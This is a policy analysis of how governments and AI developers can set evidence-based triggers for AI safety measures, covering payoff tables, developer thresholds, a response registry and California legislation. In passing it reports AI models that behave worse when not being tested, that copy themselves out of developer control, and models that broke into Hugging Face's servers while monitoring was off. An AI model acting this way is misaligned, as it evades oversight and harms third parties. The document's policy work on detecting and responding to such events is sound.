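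## How to decide when the disagreement persists

A government that can't settle the dispute about AI can adopt inexpensive measures now, announce what evidence would justify stronger ones, and look for that evidence before deciding on them. People on opposite sides can support this plan because each side expects the evidence to favour its view.

### Policies that change with the evidence

When a disagreement persists, planners can use an adaptive policy. They begin by choosing signposts, which are measurements that should come out differently depending on who is right. One signpost for AI is how much faster research moves at companies that rely on AI to do it. Planners then decide in advance what result will trigger a response and what that response will be. Britain's Environment Agency manages London's flood defences this way. Under its Thames Estuary 2100 plan, it monitors sea level and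 other indicators, and can bring forward major decisions if the water rises faster than expected.

Rules are politically easier to agree on before a warning, when nobody knows which company it will affect. Afterwards, the affected company has a strong incentive to argue that the event doesn't count.

Evidence is worth gathering only if it could change a decision. The value of information is the expected result of deciding with the evidence minus the expected result of deciding without it. Most regulators would gain little from learning whether language models have grounded understanding, since the answer wouldn't change the case for incident reports or backups. It would be much more useful to learn that a model behaves worse when nothing suggests it is being tested, because companies could respond by giving the model less authority.

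Evidence is also worth more when a decision is hard to undo. Nobody can recall model weights once a developer has published them. By contrast, a government can end a halt to training, although it can't give back the lost time. This favours reversible steps while evidence is still coming in. But waiting isn't always reversible, because hospitals and banks may come to depend so heavily on an AI system that switching it off would do serious harm.

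### Adding a warning to the payoff table

In the earlier example with invented numbers, a government chose between no new measures, a package of reporting and testing, and a halt. A fourth option is to adopt the package and order a halt only if a warning appears. Suppose the warning comes in 60% of cases where systems have unintended aims and in 10% of cases where they don't. If w is the chance of a warning in a given state, the option's value in that state is

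(1 − w) × V(package) + w × V(halt)

For brittle systems this gives 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−30) = 0.6. For systems with unintended aims it gives 0.4 × (−60) + 0.6 × (−5) = −27.

| Option | Brittle systems | Capable, controllable systems | Capable systems with unintended aims | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new measures | 0 | 0 | −100 | 95 |
| Package of reporting and testing | 4 | 6 | −60 | 55 |
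| Halt to training | −30 | −40 | −5 | 46 |
| Package, plus a halt if a warning appears | 0.6 | 1.4 | −27 | 22 |

The fourth option dominates inaction because it does better in every state. Its largest regret is less than half that of the halt, which was previously the best option under minimax regret.

If p is again the probability of unintended aims and the other two states are equally likely, the option's expected value is 1 − 28p. It beats the package alone when p is above about 11%, and it beats an immediate halt when p is below about 62%. These limits are the starting estimates that a warning, or its absence, should move to about 42%, where a halt becomes better than the package. Someone who starts at 11% should rise to 42% after seeing the warning, and someone who starts at 62% should fall to 42% after seeing none. For anyone who starts below 11% or above 62%, the warning has no value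 because it wouldn't change the decision. For someone who starts at 42%, it is worth about 11.6 units, half the value of a perfect warning.

The worried forecasters who ended with a median of 20% should therefore prefer the fourth option, which has an expected value of −4.6 for them, against −8 for the package and −29 for an immediate halt. A sceptic at 0.12% would still oppose the halt after a warning, because the warning would raise that estimate only to about 0.7%. By the sceptic's estimate, adding the trigger to the package loses about 4 units, though the combination is still better than doing nothing. Sceptics have little reason to agree to it unless they are confident that the trigger won't go off by mistake.

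### False alarms and late warnings

The fourth option is quite sensitive to false alarms. If f is the chance of a warning when there is no danger, the option's value is 4 − 34f for brittle systems and 6 − 46f for controllable ones. The value for brittle systems falls below zero when f exceeds 4/34, or about 12%, and the option then no longer dominates inaction. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, only people who put the probability of unintended aims below about 4% would prefer to do nothing, but their objection would be reasonable.

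A quickly reversible response would help. Suppose investigators could recognise a false alarm early enough to limit the loss to 3 units in the first state and 4 in the second, a tenth of the loss from a full halt. The option would then dominate inaction until the false-alarm rate reached about 57%. It would also beat the package alone for anyone who put the probability of unintended aims above 2.5%. This assumes that the investigators would never mistake a real warning for a false one and let training resume.

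The example's most important omission is that a warning can come too late. Suppose half the warnings about unintended aims arrive after the damage is done. The government then stops training in time in only 30% of the dangerous cases, and the option's value in those cases falls from −27 to −43.5. The range of probabilities for which the option is best narrows from 11–62% to about 20–48%. If timely warnings come in just 10% of dangerous cases, the range disappears, because the government would stop dangerous training no more often than harmless training.

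The example also treats a warning as either happening or not. Real evidence is often ambiguous, and a company may hide it or a government may ignore it. A model that behaves well whenever there are signs of a test may produce no warning at all. Halting after a warning may also achieve less than halting today, because by then rivals could have caught up or published their model weights.

### Thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

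AI developers already use triggers. Mengesha writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have firmly committed in their frameworks to withhold a model that crosses a danger threshold until the required safeguards are ready. But each framework covers only one company and treats each hazard separately. Mengesha finds no explicit trigger or response for a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself.

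One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company would reach it if a model could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also reach it if the pace of progress doubled, so that one year brought what would normally take two, and automated research was plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase.

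It has been hard to tell when the company reached that threshold. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR's reviewers agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models hadn't. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation, concluded from the public evidence in early November that Anthropic was past the threshold.

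On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Acting on a forecast is a sensible response to late warnings. Benchmark trends reflect research that has already happened, and Anthropic admitted in an earlier filing that it had previously recognised an acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't check the forecast. METR had seen forecasts for future models but couldn't discuss them because of Anthropic's redactions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, even for those with access to it.

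Anthropic's response was less definite than the trigger for it. Zinner reports that the company plans to record critical development activity, use AI to look for threats from both staff and AI systems, and test alignment more systematically. Anthropic also recommends more demanding steps for the whole industry, but won't commit to following them alone. In October it had planned to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). It declared the threshold met before that framework was due.

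Anthropic went further on 30 November and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still considers a pause in development "both infeasible and undesirable". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) instead proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and describes Anthropic's recent actions as voluntary first steps. A pause in releases protects customers, but by itself it doesn't stop a company from using new models in its own research, which is the activity the threshold is about.

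### When a threshold moves

Developers can also change their thresholds. Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, and three new versions took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. In the August risk report, Anthropic listed updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting its framework after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for hacking.

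Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects that if a model crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way, its developer will change the threshold or otherwise ignore the crossing. He also expects developers to act if a model is obviously risky but still below the threshold. Thresholds would then roughly indicate what companies will do, without committing them to much. He would like companies to honour thresholds even when they think a crossing shouldn't count.

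Some changes are still improvements, such as making a threshold stricter or fixing a test that has become too easy. The California report by Bommasani and colleagues recommends that governments be able to update the numbers in their thresholds and replace measurements that stop working.

A simple rule would separate most honest corrections to a threshold from excuses. Developers could publish each change with its reasons, and apply it only to models they haven't yet tested. Any model already in testing would have to meet the old threshold, unless that threshold turned out to be badly wrong and an outside body granted an exception. This would delay some good changes by a few months, but it would stop a company from changing the threshold for a model after seeing its results.

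### A registry of planned responses

Mengesha (2026) proposes a Scenario Response Registry, where a public authority would keep descriptions of possible emergencies and the planned responses to them. AI developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file "if-then" plans stating what would make them act, what they would do, and what money and staff they had set aside.

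For example, a cloud provider might promise that if an AI model copied itself onto the provider's servers without permission, the provider would isolate those servers within an hour, keep the logs and notify the developer. The authority could compare this promise with the developer's plan. If the developer planned to delete the copy immediately, both companies would learn before any emergency that this would destroy evidence the provider meant to keep.

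Knowing what others will do also makes people more willing to act. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate negotiations, in which players contribute money to avoid a shared disaster. Contributions collapse when players don't know where the danger threshold lies, even among those who want to cooperate and understand the stakes. Companies can use a registry to see that their rivals also have plans to act, though not to find the danger threshold.

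Filing a plan takes little effort, so companies might promise things they never intend to do. Mengesha suggests that they post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. Good plans could also earn companies lighter regulation, access to public computing or eligibility for government contracts. The bonds could backfire, because a company that would lose money by failing to act has a reason to choose a trigger that will almost never be met. The authority would have to reject such triggers, and it would need expert staff to recognise them.

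The registry can work while people still disagree about whether language models understand, because they can say what they would do in an emergency without agreeing on how likely it is. A sceptic can file a plan for an event they consider absurd. Writing plans and running drills takes skilled people, so an authority should start with a few scenarios that overlap with ordinary failures, such as a stolen model or an agent that breaks into another company.

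### California's path from veto to order

California has changed course as evidence came in, but without fixing any triggers beforehand.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047, which included a "kill switch" for large models, and asks experts for a report |
| June 2025 | The experts publish the California report |
| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53, with its rules on transparency and incident reporting |
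| July 2026 | OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face, an event below SB 53's reporting threshold |
| September 2026 | Newsom signs two bills on independent AI assessors, then issues an executive order |
| November 2026 | The state publishes the recommendations that the order requested |

In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 singled out models by size and cost without considering how risky their uses were. In the Carnegie Endowment guide *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues describe SB 53, the law that followed, as a way to generate evidence for later policy.

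The evidence that changed Newsom's position, cited in State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), included apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products, and AI agents that hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. The order gave officials until 16 November to assess four changes to the law: assessors working inside AI laboratories, independent checks of companies' safety documents, a kill switch, and a definition of reportable incidents that covers loss of control. Kuang (2026) points out in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed.

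The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists recommendations that go further: state safety standards for all AI companies, authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and power to cap recursive self-improvement. The proposals would also shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Legislators can introduce bills starting 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly.

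This is a fair example of learning from evidence, but not of an early warning. SB 53's reporting duty did not reveal the decisive evidence, because the breach fell below its threshold. The state then took two months to issue an order and another two to produce recommendations, which still aren't law. Under the order, officials have until May 2027 to publish the criteria for independent assessors. If AI able to replace the best researchers arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, the new rules could come too late. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) say it is too early to give up on policy, even though some people expect AI to train its own successors as early as next summer.

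SB 53 could have saved some of that time by setting a trigger in advance. For instance, it could have automatically required outside assessments if any model broke into a system its developer didn't own. Legislators who thought such a break-in far-fetched in 2025 would have lost little by agreeing to the requirement.

A kill switch helps only if somebody notices the problem in time. OpenAI's monitoring system wasn't running when its models attacked Hugging Face, so a switch might have gone unused. A shutdown law therefore needs to require monitoring and specify what the monitors must find before officials can act.

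### How much evidence to require

People on several sides of the AI policy debate say they want policy to follow the evidence, but they disagree about what counts as evidence and how much is enough. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), an article in *Science* led by Rishi Bommasani, argues that scientific understanding should guide policy and that policy should in turn help produce evidence faster. Bommasani was also a lead writer of the California report, which counts historical comparisons, simulations and adversarial testing as evidence, as well as harm that has already happened.

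Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that governments will systematically neglect some risks if they set a very high standard of evidence. They argue that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies demanded more evidence to delay regulation, and that AI companies could do the same. They want regulation to aim first at finding and studying the risks.

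These positions are closer than the slogans make them sound, since all of them favour rules that produce evidence. They differ mainly in emphasis, and Casper and colleagues worry most about what happens while governments wait. Their historical examples show that an industry can abuse calls for evidence, but not that everyone who makes them is stalling. Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't have a tobacco company's financial motive for delay, also want research before restrictions.

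A government should need little evidence to adopt a measure that is cheap and reversible, but much more to adopt one that is expensive and hard to undo. In the payoff table, reporting and testing are worthwhile however unlikely unintended aims are, while an immediate halt beats the package only if the probability of such aims is above 42%. The same principle applies to developers. Publishing the weights of a very capable model is irreversible, so a developer should need better evidence for doing so than for offering the same model through a service it can switch off.

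The standard must also account for who holds the evidence. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR judged that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support the conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Outsiders are even less able to judge the risk when a company won't let them see its data. If regulators had to prove danger before they could demand access, the companies with the most to hide would be the safest from regulation. Requiring companies to allow testing avoids this problem. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. The company asks only for an evidence-based discussion about banning the most dangerous capabilities, so it too wants more evidence for the more restrictive step.

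### Whether modest measures crowd out stronger ones

Those who expect a catastrophe may fear that agreed measures will make people complacent. In the earlier example, a government with no package had a 60% chance of halting dangerous training in time, for an expected value of −43. The package gives at least as good an expected value if the chance of a halt stays above about 31%. If warnings come in 60% of dangerous cases, the government has to honour its trigger after slightly more than half of those warnings. It is more likely to do so if the response is written into law, with money and staff already assigned, than if it has only promised to reconsider.

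California's experience gives the objection little support. SB 53 was a modest replacement for a stronger bill, yet within a year of signing it Newsom was again considering a kill switch. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI also asked for the law to "be amended to expand safeguards". But most of the pressure came from the incidents of 2026, and with fewer of them the modest law might have stayed in place indefinitely. Nobody knows whether California would have acted sooner if SB 53 had never passed.

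The wording of a law can make crowding out more or less likely. A federal law that overrides state rules turns a modest agreement into a ceiling, which is a danger with the Senate draft described earlier. Representative Lori Trahan's updated FRONTIER Act would instead set a federal floor, according to Hashim and colleagues, and a floor normally leaves states free to go further. Newsom asked for the same thing in September (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight*, 2026). Anyone who supports a modest measure as a first step should check that it doesn't forbid stronger measures later.

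### Whether every view gets a veto

A robust measure has to be better than inaction under every serious view, so a single group could block a measure by insisting that it does harm. Companies could exploit this by funding a view that rejects regulation and presenting it as serious. Even if everyone acted in good faith, the list of robust measures would shrink as more groups joined the discussion.

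The test doesn't give anyone that much power, because it only identifies measures people can adopt without settling their dispute. They can still adopt others. A legislature can pass a licensing law by majority vote if it openly defends the contested belief the law depends on. The test doesn't give inaction special protection either. If critics show that incident reporting would strengthen a few large companies, supporters can change the rule, for example by exempting small firms.

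A government can also slightly relax the requirement that a measure help in every state, and ask only that nobody expect to lose more than a small amount. With a false-alarm rate of 20%, the fourth option loses about 3 units in the harmless states and gains 73 in the dangerous one. People who are nearly certain that AI is harmless could reject this option under strict dominance, but not under a rule that allows expected losses of up to 5 units. Someone still has to choose the limit, and people who expect to bear the losses will want a lower one.

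### Who pays and who chooses the triggers

A developer that sets its own trigger has a reason to set it too high, because the developer and its customers bear the burden of most false alarms, while a missed warning can harm anyone. Mengesha adds that companies resist fixed triggers because these limit managers' freedom and reveal trade-offs managers would rather keep private.

Monitoring for warning signs costs money even if none ever appear. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20% extra computing power. A company that monitors voluntarily is at a disadvantage against one that doesn't, which is a good reason to require monitoring by all developers of similar models. Users will bear part of the burden through higher prices or slower products.

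A state could cover some of the losses from a halt that turned out to be unnecessary. Similarly, governments often compensate farmers when officials kill their animals to stop a disease, partly so that farmers will report the first sick cow. Taxpayers may not want to compensate some of the richest companies in the world, so the money could come from a fund that all frontier developers pay into. Hospitals and other customers that lost an essential service should be compensated first, and a developer that had hidden evidence should get nothing.

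Outside assessors can choose and check triggers more impartially than developers, but only if they don't depend on the developers for work. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers. Lost Coast Outpost reports that the state's panel wants officials to consider assigning assessors to developers, so that a developer couldn't hire a more agreeable one. For the registry, Mengesha proposes an independent technical panel with rotating members.

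Even an independent panel's choice of trigger won't be neutral, because a stricter trigger suits some beliefs better than others. Suppose the panel could replace the example's trigger with one that gives false alarms in only 1% of harmless cases but catches only 30% of dangerous ones. Sceptics would prefer the replacement because it reduces their expected loss, compared with the package alone, from about 4 units to 0.4. Anyone who puts the probability of unintended aims above about 18% would prefer the original, and the worried forecasters' median is just above that, at 20%.

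The panel could use both triggers. The sensitive one would start an investigation and a short pause for the developer concerned, and only the stricter one would lead to a general halt. Sceptics should also get triggers that relax the rules. For example, a reporting duty could end if it has produced nothing useful after several years. The panel also needs members from outside both the AI industry and the safety organisations. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face's servers, and Hugging Face had had no say in how OpenAI tested them.
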